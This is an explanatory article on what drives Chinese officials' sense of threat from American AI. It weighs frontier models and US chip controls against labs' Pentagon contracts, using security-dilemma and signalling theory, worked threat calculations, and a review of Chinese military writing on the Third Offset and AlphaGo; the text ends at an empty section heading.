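# What drives Beijing's sense of threat from American AI: civilian models and chip controls, or defense contracts?

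## What is the disagreement about?

The United States and China build almost all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence, and officials in each country treat the other's progress as a security matter. In the United States, private companies do most of this work. Since October 2022, Washington has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and American politicians and executives regularly describe the two countries as being in a race. Since late 2024, the leading American AI companies have also worked openly for the US military.

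Observers disagree about whether the Chinese government is alarmed by America's civilian AI models and chip controls or by its defense contracts. The argument usually comes up when an AI company signs or refuses a contract with the Pentagon. Critics of such contracts warn that they will convince Beijing that American AI is a weapons program. Defenders answer that Beijing is already alarmed, for reasons that have little to do with any contract.

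### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and the frontier labs are the companies that build them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and is less loaded. An American and a Chinese official who both use the term may therefore mean different things.

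Chip controls are US export rules that limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department issued the first sweeping set in October 2022 and added more in 2023 and 2024 (*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026). The Trump administration has since pursued a truce over technology. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) attributes this to fear of China's export controls on rare earths.

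Two American blacklists are easy to mix up. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations to which exports need a license, so it limits what a Chinese firm can buy. The 1260H list, named after a section of a US defense law, is the Pentagon's list of companies that it says support China's military. It mainly hurts a company's reputation and its chances of Pentagon business.

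The labs mostly sell the Pentagon access to their models, along with engineering help and advice. In mid-2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI won awards with a ceiling of $200 million. OpenAI's covers operational and office tasks, according to Zhang (2025), and The Intercept found that the labs' contracts also include forecasting the risks of future models. *Drawing the Line* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, reports that eight companies had agreed by May 2026 to put AI on classified military networks. Anthropic was not among them. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

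### The capability view

One view is that Beijing fears what American AI can do, objects to the rules that keep China from catching up, and takes Washington's talk of a race as a plan to stay ahead for good. On this view, Beijing would feel the same way with or without Pentagon contracts. No single author has set out this position in full, and its parts come from people who were mostly arguing about something else.

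The argument about capability comes from *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which considers the possibility that very powerful AI would give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way indefinitely by every means of power. Patell and Guest doubt that this is technically possible, but they argue that a foreign government might believe it is, and might attack first to stop the United States from getting there. That fear is about the model, whoever its customers are. A lab that sold only to banks and hospitals would still provoke it, because the US government could buy the same model later.

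In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo blames the rising risk of conflict on chip controls and the belief behind them, that whichever country reaches AGI first wins. In one of Triolo's scenarios, Beijing believes that American companies using Taiwanese-made chips are close to AGI, and it acts against Taiwan in a way it would not otherwise have considered. This could happen without any defense contract, although Triolo adds that close collaboration between labs and their governments makes misunderstanding more likely.

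Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a security dilemma in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. They cite a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. They judge that China does not yet appear to be racing but may feel compelled to if the narrative of a race becomes widely accepted. An article in Responsible Statecraft adds that breakthroughs come more from companies than from governments, and quotes a scholar who traces the AI security dilemma to market forces that states do not control. Even an early critic of Anthropic's 2024 partnership with the defense contractor Palantir argued in the newsletter Nonzero that the industry deepens the rivalry in ways beyond Pentagon work, because so many of its lobbying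 pitches invoke a Chinese threat.

All of this concerns the sources of Beijing's alarm. The capability view needs two more arguments to support the claim that a defense contract adds little to that alarm.

One argument is that Beijing already counts the labs as part of the American state. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military writers reacting to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities". Someone who already assumes this would learn little from a signed contract. The other argument is that the Pentagon has so many suppliers that, from Beijing's perspective, it has frontier AI whichever lab refuses to work with it. Pentagon officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the military had kept immediate access to the most advanced systems despite the ban on Anthropic, and that it had recently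 integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release.

### The integration view

The opposing view is based on American intentions. Chinese planners can watch a civilian AI industry grow and remain unsure what Washington will do with it. They are less unsure once labs install their models on classified networks and the Pentagon announces it in a press release. Like the capability view, this one combines arguments from several authors, and some of them contributed to both.

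Patell and Guest list three things about which a rival government may be uncertain: whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would want to use one to threaten other countries' survival. A rival could learn little from a defense contract about what is technically possible, but perhaps a good deal about what Washington wants. Their proposal that the United States could lower the risk of war by demonstrating restraint makes sense only if Beijing's reading of American intentions can change.

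Who runs a project may matter as well as what it can do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a set of proposals for governing frontier AI, argues that rival states would worry more about a project that the US government ran alone than about one with the same technology that it shared with companies and allies, because Washington could hardly persuade all those partners in secret to support a surprise attack.

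Chinese scholars have directly expressed concern about military integration. In an interview reprinted as the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Anthropic and the Risks of AI Military Applications and Their Governance* (2026), Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University warned that the Pentagon's push to integrate AI could fuel a global arms race, and that forced militarization blurs the line between the commercial and military sectors. Zhang Aoran, writing for the same center, looks beyond individual deals and argues that models, cloud computing and operational data are being combined inside classified networks into a lasting system for producing military capability. One commentator cited in the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, a survey of Chinese commentary on the Anthropic dispute, says the episode ends any pretense that technology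 is neutral.

Another argument is that Beijing could treat a company's military ties as a reason to fear it, as Washington already does. That reasoning underlies the 1260H list and American suspicion of military-civil fusion, China's policy of using civilian firms and research for military ends. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examines that policy through the Chinese military's contract notices. Asia Times compared the Pentagon's case against Chinese firms such as the carmaker BYD with its awards to American labs. If a battery developed with a defense institute changes how Americans see BYD, a model on a classified network could change how Chinese officials see OpenAI.

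### Three claims in one

The disagreement mixes three questions. The first is what causes most of Beijing's alarm. The second is how much one lab's defense contract adds to that alarm if everything else stays the same, which is its marginal effect. The third is whether a lab should therefore feel free to sign one.

Knowing the main cause of Beijing's alarm does not settle how much a new defense contract would add to it. Threat perception can be modeled as a government's estimate of how much harm another state could do to it, multiplied by the chance that the state will try. In a hypothetical case, Beijing puts the possible harm from American AI at 100 and the chance at 10 percent, so its alarm is 10. If a lab then signs a defense contract and Beijing raises the chance to 12 percent, alarm rises by a fifth, to 12, though hardly anyone would call the contract its main source. But if Beijing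 had assumed all along that the labs answer to the Pentagon, the contract would add nothing, and capability could still be the main cause.

By the same arithmetic, if the possible harm doubles to 200, the same two percentage points add 4 to the alarm instead of 2. So even if the capability view is right and Beijing fears powerful models above all, contracts are not necessarily harmless, and there may be more reason to worry about them.

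These causes may not work separately. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) argues that the more loudly American labs describe their models as dangerous, the stronger the case in Washington for denying China chips, and the more reason Beijing has to conclude that the labs are part of a national-security project. On this account, Beijing interprets each tie between a lab and the government in light of the chip controls. The essay also mentions reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Mythos is a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. In this case, it is hard to separate alarm over the model from alarm over who was using it.

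Differences in scale also cause confusion. The integration view is mostly about frontier labs as a group moving into military work, while the defense of a particular contract is about one lab among several. Beijing may care a lot about the overall movement but very little about whether an eighth lab signs.

Whether a lab should sign a defense contract is a separate question, because Beijing's alarm is only one consideration. A lab might refuse a contract even if it would alarm nobody in China. For reasons unrelated to China's reaction, an OpenAI researcher writing in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) would prefer that the company work on science, health care and education before anything to do with weapons or spying, and gives harm to democracy as a central worry.

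Conversely, a lab could accept that its contract will alarm Beijing and sign anyway. In a *Foreign Affairs* article that Hvylya summarizes, Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul say Washington should build closer relationships with the frontier labs because China's military is prototyping AI across the force. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, an interview about the two companies' government work, one guest describes part of the job as getting the best technology to the US government first, and then to its closest allies.

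### Who speaks for China

Outsiders cannot see what China's leaders privately fear. They have the words of several official bodies, and of writers at varying distances from power.

| Who | Responsible for | Where to find their words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign ministry | Diplomacy and China's public position on world affairs | Regular press briefings, often in reply to reporters' questions |
| Defense ministry | Military diplomacy and public statements for the armed forces; the Communist Party's Central Military Commission holds command | Monthly press conferences and written statements |
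| Commerce ministry | Trade policy, including China's own export controls and its answers to US sanctions | Announcements and press conferences |
| Ministry of State Security | Civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence | Public warnings on social media, articles by its leaders |
| PLA writers | Research and teaching at the academies of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces; they do not set policy | Military journals and the newspaper *PLA Daily* |
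| University experts | Research and policy advice; they hold no authority to speak for the state | Interviews, essays and unofficial talks with foreigners |

ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) includes several of these voices. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that called for continued restrictions on chip sales to China. Asked about it, a foreign ministry spokesperson deplored "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Meanwhile, the commerce ministry rejected an American charge that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from US models, and it accused Washington of seeking a monopoly. China's state security chief had recently written that a system was needed to manage AI security risks. *Global Times*, a combative state-run newspaper, called Amodei's essay a Cold War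 playbook.

Each body mostly talks about its own work, so simple counts of statements are misleading. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) relays a protest about sanctions from the commerce ministry, which is responsible for such matters. The same officials would be unlikely to discuss a lab's contract with the Pentagon, so their silence about one reveals little. PLA writers have professional reasons to study American military AI, and would probably do so even if the country's leaders were worried mainly about chips. University experts can speak more freely than any ministry, but a foreign reader seldom knows whether officials share their views. Statements may also be tailored to their audience. The Atlantic Council's survey notes that it suits Beijing to present American AI governance as chaotic and to play up the risks of US military AI,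 so commentary on the Anthropic dispute may reflect what the authorities want Chinese readers to think as much as what they fear themselves.

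## How does a government decide that another country's technology is a threat?

Political scientists have studied this question mostly using cases from the two world wars and the Cold War, because the archives from those years show what officials told one another in private. They disagree about which facts a government uses to judge a threat, and each account implies a different reaction from Beijing to an American lab's defense contract.

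### Power and intentions

In one pessimistic theory, governments judge one another by strength alone. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Yarhi-Milo's study of how leaders and intelligence services assess their adversaries, summarizes John Mearsheimer's argument that no state can be sure what another intends, so each must assume the worst and expect a rival to be about as aggressive as its power allows. A Chinese government that reasoned this way would watch American chips, data centers and models. It would care about a defense contract only to the extent that the contract made American forces stronger.

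Stephen Walt argued against that position in the 1980s. In his theory, states ally against whichever state threatens them most, and the threat depends on that state's total power, its distance, its capacity to attack, and how aggressive its intentions look. This explains why Western Europe spent the Cold War allied with the stronger superpower against the weaker and nearer one, which power alone does not explain. A lab's defense contract doesn't change America's distance from China and adds very little to its total power. But it could add to America's capacity to attack and make its intentions look more aggressive. Walt's theory is therefore compatible with the integration view, but it doesn't settle how large either effect would be.

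Because of the security dilemma, neither effect requires ill will in Washington. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates this with British sea power. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy large enough for that could also raid a neighbor's coast and cut off its trade, as German planners knew. By the same reasoning, an American model that only defends military networks could alarm Beijing.

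Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defense and whether outsiders can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. The situation is most dangerous when attack has the advantage and the two postures look the same. Countries content with the status quo then buy the same arms as aggressors, so others can't infer a country's intentions from the weapons it buys. Europe before 1914 came close to this situation, at least in the minds of its leaders.

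If AI turns out to favor whoever strikes first, and its peaceful and aggressive uses look alike, Beijing could learn almost nothing about Washington's intentions from an AI defense contract. A peaceful United States would have signed the same contract, though it would still leave American forces better equipped.

### Telling a product from a weapon

Jervis writes that states pay special attention to actions they think a peaceful country would not take. A new transport link alarms neighboring countries more if it has no commercial value, because its only use would be military. In 1906 Britain rejected a Russian protest about British activities in a district of Persia, arguing that the area mattered to Russia only as a route for attacking India or a way to put pressure on Britain.

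This is the closest historical parallel to the integration view. A model that anyone can subscribe to resembles a railway that carries freight, while the same model on a classified network serves only the state. The parallel is imperfect, because armies also buy software for payroll and paperwork. Jervis also warns that such inferences are often wrong, because states underestimate how much they threaten others and so mistake an opponent's precautions for aggression.

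Jervis was writing about offense and defense, but for AI it is harder to distinguish civilian from military use. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe call the ease of telling the two uses apart "distinguishability", and they compare 24 technologies with which modern states have armed themselves. They examine whether the military and civilian versions differ physically, whether they come from different production processes, whether states deploy them in visibly different ways, and how fast a civilian version can become a military one. A battleship is easy to tell from a freighter because it has heavy guns and armor, and shipyards build it differently.

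Military and civilian versions of a frontier model are hard to tell apart. They are largely the same software from the same training run, and converting a civilian model for military use can take only days, as it did with Gemini. Deployment is a partial exception, because a classified network is separate from a public website. But outsiders cannot see into a classified network and mostly learn what is on it from press releases. A contract announcement may therefore be one of the few visible signs that separate military from civilian AI.

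American officials faced a similar problem with nuclear power, and Vaynman and Volpe quote some of their conclusions. In a 1957 report, the CIA estimated that a country with a fairly large civilian atomic program would need relatively little further investment to start a weapons program. By 1968, the State Department expected the countries with the most developed peaceful programs to be the closest to a bomb. These officials judged countries by their capability, without waiting for a contract or its equivalent, so their approach is a good precedent for the capability view.

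Inspections later eased the nuclear problem because reactors and enrichment plants stand apart from the rest of a country's industry, so inspectors could visit them without learning many other secrets. Inspections would be harder to apply to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear comparison and records the usual objections to it, including that AI is general-purpose, digital and difficult to detect. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control. To verify a limit, inspectors would have to look inside the systems themselves, which would reveal too much about everything else that runs on them.

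They do not discuss defense contracts, but their theory allows two inferences about how a government would interpret one. A government that cannot tell civilian AI from military AI might treat all of it as military, and a contract would then confirm what it already believed. Or it might stay unsure and rely heavily on the contract because it has little other hard information.

Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, adds that distinguishability depends on the country as well as the technology, because countries differ in how far private firms answer to the state and how closely civilian and military industry are intertwined. Kot uses Washington's view of China as the example. From the 1990s, the United States approved exports for civilian users and refused those that would directly and significantly help the Chinese military. As Chinese firms became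 harder to separate from the state and the army, Washington moved away from distinguishing between users and restricted advanced technology for the whole country.

Kot cautions that a single case gives the theory only limited support, and the case does not show that Beijing thinks about American firms in the same way. If Beijing does, a defense contract ties labs more closely to both the state and the military, and it could cast suspicion on labs that have not signed one.

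### Which signals governments believe

Another group of scholars, including Andrew Kydd, James Fearon and Charles Glaser, borrowed an idea from economics. They argue that an observer trying to learn a rival's intentions should ignore anything a peaceful state and an aggressive one could do equally easily. Promises are the standard example. An action is informative when it uses resources the state cannot recover or limits what the state can do later. A military buildup can be informative, and Yarhi-Milo quotes Glaser's argument that a buildup may convince an adversary that the state wants to expand for reasons other than its own security.

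By that standard, an AI contract is a weak signal. The 2025 contracts were capped at $200 million each, a tiny fraction of an American defense budget of more than $800 billion, and a peaceful government would want good software too. Reorganizing military planning around the models would cost far more and be harder to undo. In its quarrel with Anthropic, the Pentagon arguably made a sacrifice too, pushing away a leading supplier rather than accepting the company's limits. A Chinese analyst who took this theory seriously should learn more from that quarrel than from the contracts other labs signed.

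Restraint is also hard to signal. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, concludes that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offense and defense are distinct and neither has the advantage. Outsiders can rarely tell whether an AI system is meant for offense or defense.

Archival evidence for the theory of costly signals is mixed. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 documents and intelligence reports on three cases: British judgments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American judgments of the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter and in Ronald Reagan's second term. Leaders often disagreed about what an action meant, even when it was very costly. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was quick to see malign intentions in Soviet interventions abroad. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought the Soviets were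 merely opportunistic, even after they invaded Afghanistan. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, still believed, despite Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions, that the Soviet Union was expansionist.

Vivid information often influenced leaders more, even when the other side had given up or risked nothing by providing it. Leaders relied heavily on impressions from personal meetings. Neville Chamberlain gave weight to Hitler's private assurances, and talks with Gorbachev helped change Reagan's mind about Soviet intentions.

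Intelligence services, by contrast, put most of their effort into tracking the adversary's weapons and inferred its intentions from how many it had. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be prepared for war before January 1942.

If Chinese institutions behave similarly, intelligence analysts would judge a contract by the systems it put into service. The country's leaders might barely notice it until a vivid event, such as an airstrike planned with the help of an American model. But that is a long extrapolation, because all three cases involve a Western democracy judging a non-democracy. Yarhi-Milo explains that the records of non-democracies are too thin to study their judgments in the same way.

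### A worked example

The possible harm from American AI depends on what the technology can do and on how much of it the American military can use. The simple model of threat as harm times chance then gains a third factor:

threat = capability × share the military can use × probability of hostile use

As an example with invented numbers, suppose Beijing rates the capability of American AI at 100, thinks the US military can use 0.3 of it, and puts the probability of hostile use at 0.8. The threat is then 100 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 24.

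Now suppose a lab signs a defense contract, and a hostile United States would be 1.5 times as likely as a benign one to make such a deal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds of hostility by 1.5. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, which become 6 to 1, or a probability of about 0.857. If nothing else changes, the threat rises to 25.7, an increase of only 7 percent.

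The contract may also give the military access to more of the technology. If the usable share rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the threat reaches 42.9, 79 percent above its starting value. Most of that increase comes from the military's greater access, and much less from what the contract reveals about American intentions.

The result changes if Beijing had assumed from the beginning that the military could use 90 percent of American AI. The threat then starts at 72, and a contract that raises the share to 95 percent and the probability to 85.7 percent increases it by 13 percent, to 81.4. Doubling the capability doubles the threat in either case.

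| Beijing's starting assumptions | Usable share after the contract | Threat before | Threat after | Rise from the contract | Rise if capability doubles instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usable share 0.3, probability of hostile use 0.8 | 0.5 | 24 | 42.9 | 79% | 100% |
| Usable share 0.9, probability of hostile use 0.8 | 0.95 | 72 | 81.4 | 13% | 100% |
| Usable share 0.3, probability of hostile use 0.3 | 0.5 | 9 | 19.6 | 117% | 100% |

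So the dispute depends largely on what Beijing assumed beforehand. If it already put the share of military use at 0.9 and the probability of hostility at 0.8, the threat would start at 72. No contract could then raise it by more than 39 percent, because full military use and certain hostility would only bring it to 100.

Jervis claims that a state already inclined to see an enemy reacts more strongly. The example agrees with this in absolute terms, since the contract adds 18.9 points when the starting probability is 0.8 and only 10.6 when it is 0.3, as in the last row of the table, where Beijing starts out fairly trusting. In percentage terms, however, the trusting government's alarm grows more, so which government the contract alarms more depends on the measure used.

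The formula treats the three factors as separate, although a more capable model might also make Washington more willing to use it or lead the Pentagon to adopt it more widely. It assumes that officials revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but Weinberger and Vance hardly revised theirs. The result also depends on the figure of 1.5. If a benign United States would be just as likely as a hostile one to sign the contract, the contract is no evidence of intentions, and only the change in the usable share matters.

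### Four kinds of evidence

Beijing does not publish its estimates of these quantities, so outsiders have to infer them from its retaliation, negotiating demands, military spending and public statements, all of which can mislead.

Retaliation is some evidence of a sense of threat because it usually hurts the country that retaliates. But governments retaliate where they have the means. Chip controls are a trade measure, and China can answer them with trade measures of its own. A contract for classified AI gives Beijing far fewer ways to retaliate, since the leading American labs do not offer their models in China. If Beijing does nothing to a lab that signs one, it may be unworried, it may have no good way to respond, or it may be protecting something it values more. Jervis points out that the main drawbacks of reacting quickly and severely are the lost gains from cooperation and the greater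 danger of a needless arms race or war. A government in the middle of a trade truce would have those drawbacks in mind.

A government's negotiating demands show what it wants and thinks it can get. It makes sense for Beijing to ask Washington to lift a chip control, because Washington can do so with a new rule. It would be stranger to ask the Pentagon to stop buying American software, and Beijing could hardly check whether the Pentagon had complied. The absence of such a demand may therefore reflect the difficulty of verification. But fear can lead a government to ask for things that it is unlikely to get. Vaynman and Volpe recount that the Soviet Union proposed limits on anti-satellite weapons in the early 1980s, and the United States refused because of verification problems.

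Bargaining also distorts a state's demands. Jervis argues that a state that shows how badly it needs an agreement gives the other side a reason to demand more in return. Beijing might therefore play down the restriction that hurts it most and press loudly on a lesser one that it expects to trade away.

Military spending is hard to fake for long, but the motives behind it are difficult to separate. Jervis notes that a heavily armed state may be insecure rather than aggressive, and that pressure from a military-industrial complex can also raise spending. If China's military buys more AI, it could be responding to American defense contracts or to American civilian models, and either would call for much the same purchases. Budgets also take time to prepare, so one year's spending is hard to match to a particular event.

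Yarhi-Milo found circular reasoning in American intelligence estimates of the Soviet Union. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project Soviet forces, then used those projections to infer Soviet intentions. Anyone who assumes that China is alarmed and then treats its budget as proof makes the same mistake.

Public statements are the easiest evidence to collect and to produce, but the volume of criticism is a poor measure of alarm. A ministry loses little by condemning a Pentagon contract, and it may gain sympathy in other countries, support at home for China's own military programs, or a useful reply the next time Washington accuses a Chinese company of helping the PLA. It would have these reasons even if nobody in Beijing were frightened, so the criticism may be propaganda, sincere, or both.

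Silence is also hard to interpret, because a government that admits fear admits weakness. Jervis argued that a state with weaker nuclear forces does better if it convinces its stronger rival that it sees no meaningful gap between them, because the rival then cannot count on it to back down. Chinese officials who privately thought that American military AI was far ahead would likewise have a reason to appear unconcerned in public.

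Protest can also backfire. When the US Senate considered the treaty that created NATO in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any country that felt threatened by it had a guilty conscience. A Chinese complaint about labs working for the Pentagon would invite the same answer, along with questions about China's own military-civil fusion. A frightened government might keep quiet for these reasons, but they are not evidence that Beijing has done so, and a government that was not worried would be quiet too.

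Outsiders learn more from a statement that goes against the speaker's interest, such as an admission of Chinese weakness in a military journal for Chinese officers. Even then, officers who want a larger budget have reason to admit weakness.

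## What first alarmed Chinese military writers: AlphaGo or the Pentagon's AI strategy?

In November 2014 the Pentagon announced a strategy for keeping its technological lead over China and Russia. Sixteen months later AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, beat one of the best human players in the world. Chinese military writers reacted to both the statement of military intent and the civilian advance, so their articles from 2014 to 2022 are an early test of the integration and capability views. The test is messy because the two events came so close together and many authors discussed them side by side.

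### The Third Offset

Chuck Hagel, then the US defense secretary, set out the strategy in a speech on November 15, 2014, and it became known as the Third Offset. An offset strategy uses superior technology to cancel an opponent's strengths. The United States had pursued two during the Cold War, and the second produced stealth aircraft and satellite positioning. The third was a response to the missiles and air defenses that China and Russia could use to keep American forces at a distance.

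Chinese military academics responded to the Third Offset Strategy almost at once. Wood (2016), in *Chinese Perceptions of the "Third Offset Strategy"*, dates one newspaper article, by the air force academics Wang Peng and Shao Dan, to the day of the speech. Wang and Shao thought the strategy extended existing American policy toward China, and they expected Washington to have trouble paying for it and keeping the technology from spreading. Early in 2015 Ye Jianjun, a professor at a PLA academy, called the strategy "Cold War thinking" that would harm international relations. Ye's article appeared in the journal of a Ministry of State Security think tank.

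These writers were reacting to American military plans, but they saw AI as a small part of those plans. In 2016 three researchers at a state-owned missile maker described precision-guided weapons and electronic warfare as the core of the strategy. They mentioned smarter weapons mainly as a remedy for jamming, which the Americans had watched Russia use in Ukraine. As late as January 2017, Fan Gaoyue, a retired senior colonel and former chief specialist at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, summarized the Chinese debate without using the words "artificial intelligence". *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy* (Fan, 2017) listed undersea drones, hypersonic aircraft, lasers and electromagnetic guns, and the closest items to AI were automated and "smart" weapons.

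According to Fan, Chinese newspapers and journals had published hundreds of papers on the strategy in a little over two years. Some writers thought it was a trap to draw China and Russia into an arms race on American terms. Others called it a hoax to cover up American weakness, and still others took it at face value, as an effort to stay ahead. Carter's advisers had disagreed similarly about Soviet moves.

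So Chinese military writers were less alarmed than the amount they wrote suggests. They had nothing to fear from the strategy if they thought it was a hoax, and a reason not to respond if they thought it was a trap. Fan noted that the second offset had contributed to the collapse of the Soviet economy, and expected China to develop the weapons it needed most instead of matching the United States program for program.

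Other researchers think the Third Offset strategy made a deeper impression. A Hoover Institution paper says China's reaction to it shaped the priority the PLA gives to military innovation under Xi Jinping. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, a long study of Chinese-language sources, found that PLA researchers followed the strategy closely. They worried about a "technological surprise attack" and about falling a generation of equipment behind the Americans, as the PLA had when armed forces adopted information technology. China's defense white paper of July 2019, which Brookings (2020) quotes, still warned of technology surprise and a widening generation gap.

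### AlphaGo

Go is an ancient Chinese board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie in May 2017. The program used one kind of neural network to judge positions and another to choose moves. Its designers trained it on games between human experts and then on games it played against itself, and it found moves that professionals had not considered.

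DeepMind was based in London, but Google owned it, and Chinese military writers treated its success as American. Kania's *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017), written just after Ke Jie's defeat, argues that the PLA usually learns from other countries' wars, but that a game had now influenced its thinking about AI. The first match prompted high-level seminars, and within weeks *China Military Science*, a journal of the Academy of Military Science, published a summary of a workshop on what the match meant for military command.

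PLA strategists likened AlphaGo's play to a commander's work, since a general also weighs positions and plans ahead against an opponent. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting*, one of the lessons they drew was that a machine could devise better tactics than a person in something close to a war game. The comparison is limited because both Go players can see the whole board and the rules never change, unlike in war. Some PLA authors cautioned that AI was not all-powerful, but Kania also found a tendency toward "perhaps irrational enthusiasm".

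PLA writers call the spread of AI through warfare "intelligentization", and command has remained one of their main concerns. NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the US National Defense University, reports that 132 of 370 articles in *PLA Daily* in 2023 referred to the subject. Forty of them dealt with military decision-making, compared with 27 on unmanned weapons. This is consistent with AlphaGo having had a lasting influence, but the PLA had other reasons to want help with decisions, since its officers lack combat experience and its commanders tend to keep decisions in their own hands.

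The Pentagon's best-known AI project did not yet exist at the time of the Lee Sedol match, so Google could not have been working on it. The PLA's interest in AlphaGo therefore didn't depend on a defense contract. This is good evidence for the capability view, and it agrees with research Patell and Guest cite on Chinese military writers who treated private firms' abilities as belonging to the state.

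### A count of 140 articles

The most systematic comparison of the two events is *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a Lancaster University study by Jinghan Zeng published in *International Affairs* in March 2025. Zeng searched CNKI, China's largest academic database, for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. The search returned 140 articles from 1988 to 2022, totaling more than 800,000 Chinese characters. Military officers, defense engineers, policy analysts and academics wrote most of them. Zeng reviewed every article and used software to count words and the phrases around them.

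In the earliest article, from 1988, Qian Xiaojiang discussed American decision-support software and urged China to feel "some sense of urgency" about it. Few others appeared for more than 25 years. The number of publications began to rise in 2015 and 2016. Zeng links this rise to both the Third Offset and AlphaGo, arguing that each made China feel insecure and compelled to react.

Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, and the sample as a whole names it more often than all other countries combined, including Russia, Japan, Britain and Israel. The most common phrases around the name include "American AI", "American national defense" and "US military". The other 50 articles, more than a third of the sample, discuss military AI without mentioning the United States.

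The most cited and downloaded article explains how AlphaGo works and argues that such methods could transform military decision-making. One of its three authors is Hu Xiaofeng, a major general at the PLA's National Defense University who led the university's work on war-gaming. In another article from 2016, Hu warned about AI: "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up." Hu reasoned that China could catch up on older technologies by buying equipment and taking its time, but that a war might come before it caught up on AI.

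In the same passage, Hu credits a second inspiration, Deep Green, a Pentagon research program of the 2000s that tried to predict how a battle would develop and offer commanders options. Hu was impressed by both a civilian program and a military one, so the line about AlphaGo doesn't prove that AlphaGo frightened the PLA.

Wang Li, of the state-owned defense electronics company CETC, was more concerned with American intentions. In 2017, Wang described the Third Offset as an attempt to widen the gap with potential opponents and warned that "being backward means being under the control of others". CETC is not part of the PLA, and it stood to gain from the military AI research Wang recommended.

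Zeng does not rank the two events, and the evidence doesn't allow a firm ranking. The Pentagon's strategy came first, but the articles Zeng cites for the view that the Third Offset was a plan to exploit AI date from 2017 and 2020, after AlphaGo had made AI famous in China. The writers Wood and Fan describe saw a broader contest over weapons. The Pentagon's strategy may have raised the alarm about American technology in general, and AlphaGo may then have turned that alarm toward AI. This account is plausible but rests on few articles.

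Zeng's selection method may also favor AlphaGo. An article on AlphaGo's military uses was likely to have both search words in its title, while one on American strategy could easily have neither. Ye's article has neither in its Chinese title, and neither does "Hope or Fantasy", another early response to the Third Offset that Wood cites. If Fan is right about the hundreds of papers, most Chinese writing on the strategy lies outside the sample. Citations are also a doubtful measure of alarm, because engineers cite papers for clear technical explanations, and a paper from 2016 had six years to collect citations.

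Word counts also cannot show what caused what. Chinese authors may name the United States often because they fear it, because they want to copy it, or because the Pentagon publishes more than other defense ministries. Zeng finds considerable admiration as well as anxiety, and more desire to catch up with the United States than to overtake it. Kania, however, concluded in 2017 that the PLA saw itself as close to overtaking the United States. Both relied on public writing, and Zeng cautions that the articles do not represent the Chinese military's official position.

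The sample ends in 2022, the year of the first sweeping chip controls and ChatGPT's release, so it can't show how either changed the discussion. Zeng's later article, *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), finds that this civilian product raised Chinese fears about strategic competition and the security of the regime.

Only Zeng's sample of Chinese military writing includes the years before Hagel's speech. The other surveys start too late to settle the order of events. CSET, a Georgetown research center, examined 58 articles from 2016 to 2020 and later used 59 from 2020 to 2022 to study the obstacles that Chinese defense experts see. RAND (2026) drew on more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025.

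### The White House reports and China's AI plan

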